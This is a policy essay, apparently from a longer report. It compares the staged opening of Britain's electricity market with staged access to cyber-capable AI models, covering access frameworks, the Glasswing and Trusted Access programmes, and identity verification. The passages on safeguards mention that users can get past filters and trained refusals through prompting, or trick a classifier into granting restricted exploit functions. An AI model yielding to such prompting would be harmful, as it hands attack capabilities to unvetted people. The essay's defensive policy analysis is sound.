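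In its first electricity directive, 96/92/EC, the European Union (1996) required each member state to open a minimum share of its electricity market. That minimum was the share of all EU electricity that went to sites using more than 40 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year. The threshold later fell to 20 GWh and then to 9 GWh, which raised the minimum. Each government could mostly decide which customers made up its share, though it had to include every site using more than 100 GWh a year. Identical factories on either side of a border could therefore have different rights. The European Union's *Directive 2003/54/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2003) replaced this system with two opening dates, one for households and one for all other customers.

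Japan completed its first three steps in five years, but the last came eleven years later. The government considered opening the household market in a 2007–2008 review and decided against it, and ministers returned to the idea only after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. In England, the water market opened to businesses, charities and public bodies in 2017. The water regulator had studied a household stage the year before, but the Government did not go ahead with it. The process stopped at the business stage because the law that opened that market set no date for households.

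### How Britain arrived at its dates

Britain's timetable for opening its electricity market came out of a negotiation about contracts. In *The Creation of a Market for Retail Electricity Supply*, Littlechild (2010) reconstructs that negotiation from the Department of Energy's internal history of privatisation.

The Government's plan of February 1988 barely mentioned choice of supplier. By July 1989 ministers intended to let every customer choose a supplier from January 1990. The industry objected because Britain had more power stations than it needed, and open competition would push prices down. Generators feared that they would not recover their costs. They also doubted that they could sign the long, expensive contracts with British Coal that the Government might insist on. The regional electricity companies would commit to long contracts with the generators only if some of their own customers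 could not switch supplier.

On 6 September the generators and regional companies jointly proposed that the regional companies keep a monopoly over every customer below 1 MW, about 70% of the market, with contracts of up to fifteen years. The Department worked out two alternatives. It could ban competition below 1 MW for five years and then review the ban, or set a schedule for opening competition to every customer within eight years. Officials expected the industry to accept the first option and Littlechild, the new regulator, to reject it. Their advisers thought that his open opposition would unsettle investors.

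The Energy Secretary put the fixed schedule to the industry's chairmen on 25 September and gave them until the end of the day to propose a better one. They proposed a monopoly over customers below 1 MW for four years, then over those below 100 kW for four more, and none after that. Other ministers asked for six years instead of eight, but the Department advised that a shorter period would make the coal negotiations very difficult.

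British Coal then refused to sign for longer than three years on the terms offered, so the eight-year timetable lasted longer than the contracts that had justified it, though the Government used the remaining monopoly to arrange new coal contracts when the first ones ran out. The British intervals are poor evidence about how long a stage should last because they largely reflect how long the sellers wanted captive customers. The sellers had a strong position because the Government needed their signatures to complete the privatisation on time.

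### Trouble at the 100 kW stage

The negotiators thought of the stages in terms of electricity demand, but the people who had to run the market were more concerned with the number of meters, which grew very differently from demand.

| British electricity stage | Sites or customers added | Approximate share of demand added |
|---|---|---|
| 1990, above 1 MW | 5,000 | 30% |
| 1994, 100 kW to 1 MW | 45,000 | 20% |
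| 1998–99, everyone else | 26 million | 50% |

The 1994 stage covered less demand than the 1990 stage but nine times as many sites. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Competition, Confusion, and Chaos* (1996) describes shortages of meters and modems in 1990 and gridlock in 1994 because no system existed to collect the data. According to the magazine's companion article on metering, more than half of customers' bills had to be estimated.

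Parliament was still discussing the episode three years later, when the energy minister John Battle said that about 5,000 commercial customers had not received their bills on time (Hansard, 1997). He was blaming the previous government, which had been in office in 1994, so he had no reason to understate the problem.

Despite the disorder, about a quarter of customers in the new class, accounting for 30% of its demand, changed supplier in the first year. By 1997–98 the figures were 41% and 53%. The largest users had moved faster when their market opened in 1990. Within about a month, 28% of them, accounting for 43% of the demand in their class, had signed up with a new supplier.

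### Opening the household market by postcode

Fitting 26 million half-hourly meters was too expensive, so the industry used load profiles for households and small businesses. These are estimates of how a typical customer's consumption is spread over the day, and they let a supplier work out what a household owed from an ordinary meter reading. Using load profiles required new software at fourteen regional companies, whose systems had to exchange data whenever a customer moved.

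The software was late. *Power deregulation faces new setback* (Harrison, September 1997) reported that two regional companies had warned they might miss the April 1998 date by five months, and that a third was also having difficulties. OFFER postponed the start to 14 September 1998, when four of the fourteen areas began. The others joined between October and January.

Within each area OFFER opened the market in three phases:

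- The first phase covered 10% of household and business customers, selected by postcode, along with every customer who already had a more advanced meter.
- About thirteen weeks later a further 30% of households joined, with all the remaining businesses.
- After roughly another thirteen weeks, everyone else in the area could choose.

By the end of 1998, 22% of customers could choose a supplier. This rose to 75% at the end of March 1999 and 100% on 24 May. OFFER had announced the first postcodes in July 1997, more than a year before they opened, and suppliers could start registering customers 28 days before each opening date.

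Customer size no longer mattered by this stage. Households in early postcodes were no better suited to competition than those in later ones. The phases limited how many people a fault could affect, and OFFER wanted a reasonable cross-section of customers in each phase so that early faults would show what was likely to go wrong later.

### Whether household choice was worth its cost

Large and medium-sized users clearly gained from a choice of supplier, and Littlechild knows of no serious dispute about this. Economists disagreed about whether households would gain, both before and after the market opened to them.

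Before the household electricity market opened to competition, Green and McDaniel (1998), in *Competition in electricity supply*, estimated that the new arrangements would cost more than £100 million a year for the first five years. They expected prices to fall but regarded most of the fall as a transfer. If a household pays £10 less and a generator earns £10 less, the country is no richer. They concluded that electricity companies and the coal industry would lose more than consumers gained, unless competition led to significant further savings in real costs.

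Littlechild replied that lower prices force companies to become more efficient. He put Green and McDaniel's estimate of the consumers' gain at over £300 million a year. He calculated that household choice would show a net benefit if a third of the price reductions came from real savings, because a third of £300 million is about what the new systems cost each year. OFFER's 1997 forecast was far more optimistic, with benefits of £6 billion to £8 billion over ten years against costs of £375 million to £1,355 million.

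The systems ended up costing about £850 million, according to *Giving Domestic Customers a Choice of Electricity Supplier* (2001) by the National Audit Office, the British government's auditor. That is about £33 per household. Ofgem let the companies recover an average of £121 million a year from customers over seven years.

By June 2000, 6.5 million customers had switched, and their bills had fallen by £299 million a year. The National Audit Office attributed £143 million of this to competition and the rest to tighter price caps on the networks. The economist Gordon MacKerron objected that part of the £143 million came from discounts for paying by direct debit or for buying gas and electricity together, which a monopoly could also have offered. Without those discounts, £83 million a year remains, less than the £121 million customers were paying for the systems. He also pointed out that the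 auditors had left out the time and trouble of switching.

This was the position about a year after the market had fully opened. Some 400,000 customers were still switching every month, so the benefits were likely to grow while the cost of the systems stayed fixed. Littlechild adds that the price caps were tighter partly because competition had revealed suppliers' actual costs, and the National Audit Office thought this plausible. Nobody has a reliable figure for how much of the fall in prices would have happened anyway. On the evidence from 2000, the household stage roughly paid for itself only if one counts the discounts.

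### Who switched, and why price caps came back

Customers who gained the right to choose a supplier did not always use it. In early 1999, 89% of customers in the areas that had opened knew they could change supplier, according to OFFER's survey. Among those who had not switched, 62% knew of only one or two suppliers, and the most common explanation was that they had no reason to change. Salespeople made a large difference. Of those who had switched, 64% had learnt about competition from a salesperson at the door, compared with 36% of everyone who knew about it.

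Suppliers sent salespeople to areas where customers were profitable and close together. The National Audit Office found that rural customers were less than half as likely as urban customers to have switched supplier, and that poorer households switched less than average. Many poorer households had prepayment meters, which made them more expensive to serve, and few companies competed for them. Around 15 million customers had stayed with their old supplier. Their only savings from competition came from the reduced price caps, and they each paid about £4 a year towards the new systems.

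The National Audit Office expected the established companies to cut their prices eventually to stop customers leaving, which would have helped those who never switched. By late 2001 nearly 40% of households had changed supplier at least once, and the established companies' average share in their home areas had fallen from 90% to 70% in two years. Ofgem judged that there was enough competition and removed the last household price controls in 2002. By April 2009 more than half of residential customers had switched.

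Price controls nevertheless returned, starting with households on prepayment meters, whose prices Britain's competition authority capped in 2017. The National Audit Office had warned in 2001 that these customers might need other protection if Ofgem lifted the controls. In 2018 Parliament passed a law under which Ofgem capped default tariffs, the prices people pay when they have not chosen a deal, from January 2019.

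Releasing an AI model in stages could produce the same gap between having a right and using it. A developer might give every small hospital access on the same day and find a year later that only those with a security team had used the model.

### Lessons for sequencing

Britain's first electricity supply licences named the individual customers that each supplier could serve outside its own region, and a supplier needed approval to add another. Soon after he became regulator, Littlechild replaced these lists with an objective threshold by granting licences to supply any customer above 1 MW. A factory could then tell from its own records whether it was eligible, and a supplier could look for business without asking permission. When the market opened to households, postcodes determined who was eligible. AI developers can't measure a user's trustworthiness the way suppliers measure electricity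 demand, but they can still base access on facts that an applicant can prove, such as being the manufacturer of a particular controller.

The British dates for opening the market were written into the companies' licences, and their share prospectuses also committed the Government to full competition by 1998. Littlechild believes that a review after five years would have let the politics of coal delay or end the process in the mid-1990s. When a new government took office in 1997, some regional companies argued against opening the household market, but ministers could cite the timetable in response. The energy economist Dieter Helm, whom Littlechild quotes, thought it somewhat cynical to set dates that fell after the next elections, but he also thought that deadlines forced companies and regulators to solve problems.

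Littlechild is defending his own policy here, and nobody can test what would have happened without it. The other schedules give him some support. The European Union set a date for households and kept it in its law. Japan and the English water market set no date for their household stage, and Japan paused for eleven years while the English water market stopped. These markets differ in many other ways, so the pattern is suggestive at best. A firm date also allowed a short delay, since OFFER postponed the household opening by about five months without reconsidering whether it should happen.

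After the trouble of 1994, OFFER set up a central body to help design the household arrangements and test the companies' systems. A supplier could enter the market only once it had completed its tests, and OFFER reviewed reports on readiness before it opened each phase. About 18,800 customers reported problems with switching in the first two years, which is few compared with the 6.5 million who had switched by June 2000. The National Audit Office warned that the true number was probably higher, and the 1994 figures measure something different. Even so, the household stage went much more smoothly than the 1994 opening, although it involved several hundred times as many customers. The main weakness was that the regulator had no legal power to make the electricity companies cooperate with the preparations, and the National Audit Office traced problems in managing the project to this.

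Britain's record is worst on protecting the customers who were still waiting to choose a supplier. When the first stage began in 1990, the regional companies cut prices by an average of 8.5% for customers who could leave and raised them by 9% for captive customers, who could not. Price controls covered the captive customers but let companies pass on almost all their costs, including expensive electricity generated from British coal. Between 1994 and 1998, the electricity that companies bought for captive customers cost about 17% more than the Pool price. Littlechild cautions against reading much into the exact figure, because companies had some freedom to decide which customers to charge for which contracts, but he accepts that smaller customers paid a considerable subsidy to the coal industry until they could switch.

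OFFER did better in 1998, when its new controls covered the whole price a household paid and required that price to fall by at least 3% in real terms in the second year. Every supplier in the household market also had to serve any household that asked, publish its prices and provide special services for elderly and disabled customers. Because the gas market had opened first, OFFER was able to respond to complaints about doorstep selling there by adding rules on training salespeople and checking that customers understood what they had signed.

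### Where the comparison fails

These procedural lessons carry over to AI better than the order of the classes or the length of the stages. Utilities delayed a benefit for practical reasons. If the meters and software had been ready in 1990 and there had been no coal contracts to protect, households would have lost nothing by choosing a supplier on the first day. Delaying access to a dangerous AI capability is meant to limit harm. A government opening an electricity market could reasonably start with the customers who were easiest to serve. A developer that did the same would start with large companies that have legal departments and existing contracts, even though giving early access to a volunteer who maintains widely used software might protect more people.

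A household that could not yet choose its electricity supplier still had electricity, and mainly needed protection from high prices. A small company waiting for an AI model may have no equivalent tool, and a price cap would not help it. In the meantime, the company depends on the repairs that early users make and on whatever restricted version the developer offers.

A steelworks that gained a choice of supplier in 1990 used up the electricity it bought and could not pass its new right to a neighbour, so regulators could ignore what early customers did with their electricity. But someone with early access to an AI model can share an account or pass on a list of flaws. Households also had to wait until the market opened in their postcode, whereas an attacker outside the first group given access to a model can look for an adequate substitute.

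Mistakes in the utility markets were also easier to undo than mistakes in releasing AI models. A customer who regretted a switch could switch again. When Independent Energy, a new supplier with 240,000 electricity customers, went into receivership in September 2000, another company took over its customers and supplied them on the same terms. In September 2001 California even withdrew all customers' right to choose a supplier, mainly so that the state could recover the cost of expensive long-term contracts. Regulators could open a stage, discover that the billing didn't work and repair it after customers had already joined. A developer can similarly close a hosted model, but it can't take back an attack that someone has already built with the model, or recall open weights.

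## Dividing users and capabilities into access classes

An AI developer would ideally sort applicants by how much protection each would provide using a model and how likely each is to misuse it. In practice, it has to rely on facts it can check, such as an applicant's job, nationality or employer's size. These facts are rough guides, and relying on any one of them leads the developer to misjudge certain kinds of applicant.

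### Sorting rules

| Rule | What it measures | Whom it tends to leave out | How an applicant could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role, such as defender, researcher or regulator | The kind of work an applicant does | People who do the work without the job title, such as volunteers who maintain software | Registering a security consultancy |
| Need | How much an applicant would lose without access | Organisations that can't describe their own weaknesses | Exaggerating the danger |
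| Ability to use access well | Skilled staff, secure systems and a record of handling incidents | Small hospitals, schools and water companies | Obtaining a certificate without changing how the organisation works |
| Size | Revenue, users or dependent organisations | Local services, and small projects whose users nobody counts | Counting every download as a user |
| Verified identity | Whether applicants are who they claim to be | People without suitable documents, and researchers who work under a pseudonym | Using a stolen identity or a colleague's account |
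| Nationality | Which government an applicant answers to | Foreign maintainers of software that people use at home | Applying through a local subsidiary or reseller |
| Order of application | How soon an applicant heard and how fast it could respond | Organisations that need a committee's approval | Submitting many applications at once |

Users' roles matter partly because different jobs need different functions. *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee and colleagues, 2025), a report on using AI access to give cyber defenders an advantage, pairs software developers and security researchers with tools that find flaws, and incident-response firms and national emergency response teams with tools that detect intrusions. Government testers are a separate case because they examine the model itself. OpenAI gave the American and British government testing institutes GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses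 fewer security requests, so that they could assess its capabilities and safeguards. These testers are most useful if they start before the first class of defenders gets access, while the developer can still change the conditions.

Users with a greater need for a model are often less able to use it. A small hospital may need better security more than almost anyone but have nobody who could run the model. If a developer adds need and ability into one score, the hospital may get the same score as a moderately exposed, moderately competent company, even though the company only needs an account and the hospital needs someone to do the work for it.

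Size can be measured by revenue or by how many people depend on an applicant's software. A volunteer with no revenue may maintain code that runs on millions of phones, so a rule based on revenue would reject them, while a rule based on dependent users would put them among the first to get access.

Access classes can be based on nationality, which is easier to check than intentions and matters to governments. When Anthropic restored access to Claude Mythos 5 in 2026, it began with a set of US organisations. But open-source projects often have maintainers in several countries, so restricting access by nationality can delay repairs to software that the favoured country depends on.

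The order in which people apply reveals almost nothing about protection or misuse. Granting access in that order is defensible only for sharing scarce computing capacity among applicants who have already passed some other test, and a lottery would do that without rewarding speed.

Price also limits who gets access, although developers rarely present it as a rule. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page, security professionals can apply only if they have a paid plan or another billed account. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens (word fragments the model reads) and $125 per million output tokens once a partner's free credits ran out. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, starts at $8 and $40, about two-thirds less. A volunteer who meets every other requirement may still be unable to afford to scan a large program.

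### The differential access framework

Ee and colleagues start from a complaint about how developers decide on access. Developers ask how people could misuse a capability, but they seldom ask systematically which defenders could adopt it safely. The framework has three approaches, which become stricter as the capability becomes more dangerous:

- **Promote access.** The developer releases the capability openly or encourages particular defenders to adopt it, for example with early access or subsidies. This suits modest capabilities, and those that open models already match.
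- **Manage access.** Approved classes get more than the public does, and the developer monitors them. This suits medium-risk capabilities and some high-risk ones.
- **Deny by default.** Only a few carefully vetted defenders get in. Ee and colleagues reserve this for extreme cases, such as a system that would give a small criminal group the skills of a state agency.

Even the strictest approach is meant to benefit some defenders. A developer that lets no one else use the model can still run simulated attacks on a company's systems and give the company the results.

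The choice depends on what the model can do, who the defenders are and what the developer is trying to achieve. To measure what the model can do, Ee and colleagues suggest a seven-level scale from the UK's AI Security Institute, which runs from 0 (no cybersecurity skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). The developer should go by the model's highest score in any area, so a model that scores 2 at one kind of task and 5 at another counts as a 5. However, filters that remove the dangerous skill from the public version can justify wider access.

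The framework scores defenders on maturity and criticality. Maturity combines how secure an organisation already is with how readily it could adopt a new tool. Criticality is how much depends on the organisation. Ee and colleagues identify three groups worth favouring:

- Keystone defenders, such as the makers of major operating systems, score high on both.
- Low-maturity critical actors, including many energy and water operators, matter a great deal but lack the staff to use the model.
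- Force multipliers, such as independent security researchers, are less critical themselves but can find flaws in everyone else's software.

The first two groups have priority over the third. Which members of a group go first depends on the goal, and a narrow goal makes the choice easier. A broad goal like "reducing flaws in open-source software" leaves thousands of candidates. If the developer narrows it to catching flaws before software is released, the obvious candidates are the people who write the software and build its development tools. If the developer wants to remove flaws from existing software, the obvious candidates are researchers who scan large amounts of code.

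In one illustrative set of tiers, keystone defenders could automate entire operations that would look malicious from outside. Smaller security vendors, start-ups and researchers could write a proof of concept (working code that demonstrates a flaw) but could not plan a campaign against a named target. Everyone else would have a version with safeguards against both.

Ee and colleagues strongly recommend giving advanced access only to defenders that meet a baseline, including moderate security maturity and a record of resolving incidents. But they also put critical actors with low security maturity in the highest priority group. A water company with no security team could therefore have the highest priority and still not qualify for advanced access. The framework's best solution is to help such organisations indirectly, as in one of its four example schemes, which gives early access to firms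 that build security products for energy companies.

Ee and colleagues leave the assignment of organisations to tiers for later research, so two developers could follow all their advice and still admit different organisations. They regard the effects on competition as outside their expertise.

### One scheme, step by step

The most widely applicable of the four schemes covers security researchers, including "white-hat" hackers, who look for flaws so that the owner can fix them. A proof of concept, which is code showing that a flaw can be exploited, helps a software team decide which reported flaws to fix first, but a criminal can build the same code into malware. The scheme is meant to give researchers this code without giving it to everyone.

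1. The developer trains a classifier, a second program that reads requests and answers and recognises those involving dual-use work. For ordinary users, it blocks requests to write a proof of concept.
2. Researchers apply for an exemption, perhaps through a university or a bug-bounty programme (in which a company pays outsiders who report flaws). The developer checks who they are.
3. An approved researcher works with the ordinary model most of the time. To use the restricted functions, the researcher has to authenticate again.
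4. The classifier then lets the request through, and the developer keeps a more detailed log than it would for an ordinary user.
5. The developer watches the logs for signs that a researcher is abusing the access or that somebody has stolen the account.
6. Governments could offer a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for developers that open a prescribed range of functions with suitable safeguards, and for researchers who use them.

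The scheme could include tens of thousands of people, far more than a developer could select by hand. It depends heavily on the classifier in the first step, because ordinary users who can trick it get the researchers' functions without their obligations. The logs are also a problem for honest applicants, whose requests may describe a client's unrepaired flaws.

### Three tiers run by regulators

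Ee and colleagues wrote mainly for developers. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain propose tiers run by regulators and named after what people use the systems for.

| Tier | Users | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI for Learning | Students, teachers and the public | Deliberately limited capability; anonymous use and open weights are acceptable |
| 2. AI for Exploration | Researchers, software developers and businesses | Registration, identity checks and monitoring, which tighten as capability rises |
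| 3. Full-Scale Frontier AI | Vetted organisations with approved purposes | Hosted or structured access only, with a record of every use |

A regulator would place a system by looking at its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and its declared use and demonstrated safety (S). Each of these yields a tier from 1 to 3, and the system goes into the highest:

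T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

Suppose a company submits a tutoring program for schools. Its declared use would place it in tier 1 and its capability in tier 2, but it can work unsupervised for long periods and has authority to send messages and spend money. The regulator would put the whole program in tier 3 because of that autonomy, so a company could not avoid vetting by describing a powerful agent as educational.

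The same formula would heavily restrict general-purpose models, because one dangerous skill would put the entire model in tier 3. Even an accountant who wanted help with a spreadsheet would need to belong to a vetted organisation. A filtered version might fall into a less restrictive tier if the regulator treated it as a separate system.

Toh and Jain recommend that independent evaluators, such as national AI safety institutes, certify the tiers. They compare the international role they have in mind to that of the IETF, which publishes the internet's technical standards. In their view, developers can classify their own systems quickly but nobody checks the result, while legal thresholds carry authority but are slow and coarse. They accept that their proposal needs institutions able to do the work, and that restricting the best systems concentrates capability in fewer hands.

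Toh and Jain's formula sorts systems, whereas Ee and colleagues also sort users. Within tier 3, Toh and Jain would decide access by legitimate need, organisational responsibility, safeguards and the consequences of misuse, but they do not rank applicants or set the order in which they get access. A regulator using their scheme would know that Mythos Preview required vetting, but would still have to decide whether a bank or a browser maker should get it first.

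### A selected list: Project Glasswing

Anthropic itself chose the first users of Mythos Preview. When it launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, it named eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and admitted at least 40 other organisations. Anthropic expected them to look for flaws in their own code, examine compiled programs and simulate attacks on their systems. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits, gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, and let individual open-source maintainers apply through a separate programme. Partners were to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

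The expansion on 2 June had a clearer selection rule. According to Anthropic, a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners it would affect more than 100 million people. The roughly 150 new organisations were in more than 15 countries and included power, water, healthcare and communications providers. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had also received access.

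The figure of 100 million is Anthropic's own estimate. Unlike the thresholds for British electricity customers, it does not let a software company work out whether it qualifies. Qualifying also matters commercially, because if only one of two competing security firms has Mythos, the other is at a disadvantage unrelated to its staff or data. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described the developers as a new centre of power in the industry for this reason.

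Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced cyber tools. On 6 October it moved towards open applications by expanding its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously offered a single level of access to its Opus and Sonnet models. The programme now has three tiers, each including a Mythos model, and Glasswing's members are moving into the Specialized Access tier. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2 and made it available through the programme.

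### Applications in tiers: Trusted Access for Cyber

In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, in which individuals could pass an automated identity check and a limited set of organisations could use more permissive models. On 14 April it announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it wanted to avoid "arbitrarily deciding who gets access" and to rely instead on clear criteria that it could increasingly apply automatically. *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an action plan OpenAI published that April, argued that limiting such models to a very small number of partners was a mistake because attackers would not wait.

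By 7 May the programme had three levels. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explained them with the example of a user who wants to check that a repair has worked and asks for working code that exploits a published flaw.

- With the default GPT-5.5, the request is outside what the safeguards allow, and the user gets a refusal or a safer alternative such as a program that checks for vulnerable versions.
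- A verified defender using GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access gets the exploit and instructions for testing it. If the defender then asks the model to run the exploit against a live website, it declines.
- GPT-5.5-Cyber carries out the live test too. OpenAI offered this version in a limited preview to defenders of critical infrastructure, for work such as authorised penetration testing, in which someone attacks a system with its owner's permission.

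From 1 June, individuals had to use a phishing-resistant login to access the most permissive models. Organisations could instead confirm that their own login systems resisted phishing. The rules for the widest class were fairly objective, but OpenAI used its judgement to choose members of the top class.

OpenAI's programme had thousands of users and Anthropic's Glasswing had about 50 partners, but the companies were giving access to different kinds of model, so these numbers don't show that OpenAI was more generous. Glasswing's partners received a model that Anthropic considered a leap in capability. Most people in OpenAI's programme received an existing model that refused less often, and OpenAI did not expect even GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than ordinary GPT-5.5. Under the framework of Ee and colleagues, a developer should give fewer people access to a far more capable model than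 to an existing model with fewer refusals.

Critics found the same gap in both companies' programmes. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, observed that US federal agencies and critical infrastructure seemed less involved than technology firms, and that developers design these programmes without seeing classified threat intelligence. Glasswing's June expansion addressed part of this criticism. Writing in Lawfare, contributors to the original differential access report argued that neither company had a concrete strategy for using access to improve defences at the organisations most in need. OpenAI's action plan proposes to reach small hospitals, school districts and water utilities through security contractors, industry bodies and government-supported programmes. This approach is sensible because it doesn't require a hospital to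 run the model, but the plan gives no numbers or dates by which to judge it.

### Staging a whole model or one capability

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, it withheld all of the model's capabilities, so even a company that wanted it to write accounting software had to wait. Anthropic said it lacked safeguards strong and precise enough to separate dangerous uses from the rest, and on 2 June it wrote that, as far as it knew, no other developer had them either. A week later it announced Fable 5, a filtered Mythos-class model for wider use. Since then, Anthropic has mostly staged the release of particular capabilities rather than whole models.

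OpenAI did the same with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, which means that with suitable tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it in two separate sequences:

| What OpenAI released | First users | Next users |
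|---|---|---|
| Astra for general use | Organisations in Daybreak, its cybersecurity access programme | Paying ChatGPT customers and software developers, "in the coming days" |
| Astra's most advanced cyber functions | A small group of trusted testers | Defenders admitted through Daybreak Blue |

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported the order of access for general use. Before the launch, OpenAI described the order of access for cyber work. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks.

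The wait for general use and the wait for the cyber functions served different purposes. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the limited start would also give the company time to add computing capacity, because Astra is a very large model. A few days are enough to add some capacity but hardly enough to repair software, so the short wait for general use probably did little for security. The protection came from holding back the cyber functions. A developer with both reasons for delaying access should announce which one applies to each class, because otherwise customers who are only waiting for computing capacity will assume that the developer considers them dangerous.

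Staging access to one capability disrupts ordinary users much less than staging access to the whole model, provided that the filter is precise. Anthropic's product page gives limited evidence for this. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2, the same model without Fable's restrictions, scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks where the safeguards intervened. These are the company's own figures for one test, and an average can hide serious problems for the few researchers whose work resembles an attack.

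The two designs also fail in different ways. If a developer restricts a whole model, outsiders can use it only if someone with access leaks it or somebody steals the model. If the developer restricts one capability, every customer can still use the underlying model, and anyone who defeats the filter gets the restricted capability. Ee and colleagues warn that users can often get past filters and trained refusals through prompting. They suggest that a developer could instead build a narrower model, either by training a smaller one to copy only the useful defensive skills or by disrupting the parts of the original that support other skills. They add that nobody has yet shown such a model to be both safe and useful enough.

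Developers face the same choice in biology. Anthropic lets vetted life scientists apply for the advanced functions of Mythos 5.2 through a Life Sciences Verification Program, separate from the one for security teams. Separate programs let a developer give a security firm the cyber functions without the biological ones, a precaution that Ee and colleagues suggest for very capable general-purpose models. But the argument for a period of early access before public release is weaker in biology. A browser maker with early access can ship a repair to everyone within weeks, whereas a biologist mostly does better research. Unless the first users are working on something like vaccines or detection, their early access doesn't make a later public release safer, and the arrangement is closer to a permanent licence.

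### Four applicants under two rules

Suppose a developer has a model that can write working exploits, and four applicants want to use it. One possible rule, loosely modelled on Glasswing, admits organisations that meet strict security requirements if an attack on their code or services could harm more than a million people. Another, closer to the middle level of Trusted Access for Cyber, admits anyone who proves their identity, secures their account and shows that they do defensive work on systems they own or have permission to test.

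| Applicant | Rule based on reach | Rule based on identity and purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital serving 200,000 people, with one IT administrator and no security staff | Refused, because too few people depend on it | Admitted, but has nobody to use the model |
| A volunteer who maintains a file-compression library that runs in 50 million phones | Refused, because one person at home can't meet the security requirements | Admitted |
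| A 60-person security firm that protects 40 hospitals serving six million people | Admitted | Admitted |
| A student who probes other people's websites without permission | Refused | Refused, unless she joins a bug-bounty programme |

The number of applicants a rule admits is a poor measure of how much protection it provides. The first rule admits only the security firm, while the second admits the firm and two other applicants. The hospital gains almost nothing from its own account, but it gains a good deal if it hires the security firm, which has access under either rule.

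Refusing the maintainer is the most harmful mistake in the table, because 50 million phones depend on one person's code. The developer could correct it without relaxing the security requirements by having an open-source foundation run the model for the maintainer, or by scanning the library and sending them the results. OpenAI reported in April that it had reached more than 1,000 open-source projects with free security scanning, so scanning can be done for many small projects at once.

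The second rule can establish little about a user's intentions. If the student joins a bug-bounty programme, she gets permission to test certain systems and becomes eligible for access. That is reasonable if she tests only those systems, but a criminal with a genuine passport could do the same. Admitting more people also gives attackers more accounts to steal. If each account had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being stolen during the window, the chance of at least one theft would be 18% for a class of 200 and 99% for a class of 5,000.

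For this model, the developer would do better to use both rules at different access levels. People who pass the identity and purpose test could get help finding and repairing flaws, but only those who also pass the test based on reach could get working exploits. The maintainer could then use the model at home to find and repair flaws, and ask the foundation to do any work that requires exploits.

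## Verifying users and enforcing the limits

An admission rule protects people only if the developer can tell who meets it and act when someone breaks its terms. Suppose the 60-person security firm from the last example, which protects 40 hospitals, applies to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. It wants Red Team Access, the middle of three tiers, because its staff carry out authorised attacks on clients' systems and the ordinary models block that work. The firm is invented, but Anthropic published these requirements in late 2026.

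### Identity, role and authority

The firm gives its legal name, address and business registration number. The employee who applies shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. These checks make impersonation harder, but they can't establish what the applicant intends to do. They also reject honest people whose paperwork is flawed. OpenAI lists expired or blurry documents, and details that don't match the account, among the common reasons its checks on organisations fail.

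Next the firm has to show that it does security work. One proof is enough, such as a testing accreditation, full membership of an international association of incident-response teams, or recent credit for discovering a published flaw. A smaller firm with none of these needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent client reference, contract or test report with the confidential parts removed. These requirements stop someone from registering a consultancy one week and applying the next, but they also exclude a new firm founded by experienced people.

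A skilled tester with genuine credentials could still attack a network without permission. Anthropic therefore asks in-house and government teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. OpenAI likewise limits its Daybreak programme to systems that users own or have explicit permission to test. Both rules rely heavily on users' honesty, because developers often can't tell from a request who owns the server to be tested.

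*Asymmetry by Design* suggests ending access once the user has finished a specific task, such as fixing flaws in one piece of software. It also suggests that an independent body could accredit experts, which might save researchers from proving the same qualifications to every developer.

Anthropic aims to answer Red Team applications within two weeks, but has warned that high demand is slowing reviews. The target for Defense Access, the lowest tier, is two days. The highest tier has no target because Anthropic reviews every applicant in depth with the US government.

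### Contract terms and permitted functions

The contract forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage, among other things. A criminal would readily sign it, so the terms are more useful for informing honest users of the limits and giving the developer clear grounds to remove someone.

The firm must also attest that it runs background checks, controls its employees' devices and uses logins that resist phishing. These measures reduce the risk from dishonest staff and stolen accounts. However, an attestation is weaker than an inspection, and a careless firm may believe its controls are better than they are.

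After approval, an administrator must still give access to particular people, up to 75 in this tier. If the administrator adds a 76th person, everyone loses the special access until the number is back within the limit. Anthropic advises keeping the higher tiers for staff whose work needs them. OpenAI's controls also start switched off, according to its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. By default, organisations using GPT-6 Cyber through the API must connect from network addresses on an approved list, so a stolen password or key is less useful elsewhere.

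### An invented example with 10,000 applicants

Malicious applicants are probably rare, so even a good check can look bad to the people it refuses, because most of them are honest. In an invented example, 10,000 people apply and 20 are malicious. A moderate check refuses 5% of honest applicants and admits 10% of malicious ones. A strict check refuses 15% of honest applicants and admits 5% of malicious ones.

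| | Moderate check | Strict check |
|---|---|---|
| Honest applicants admitted | 9,481 | 8,483 |
| Honest applicants refused | 499 | 1,497 |
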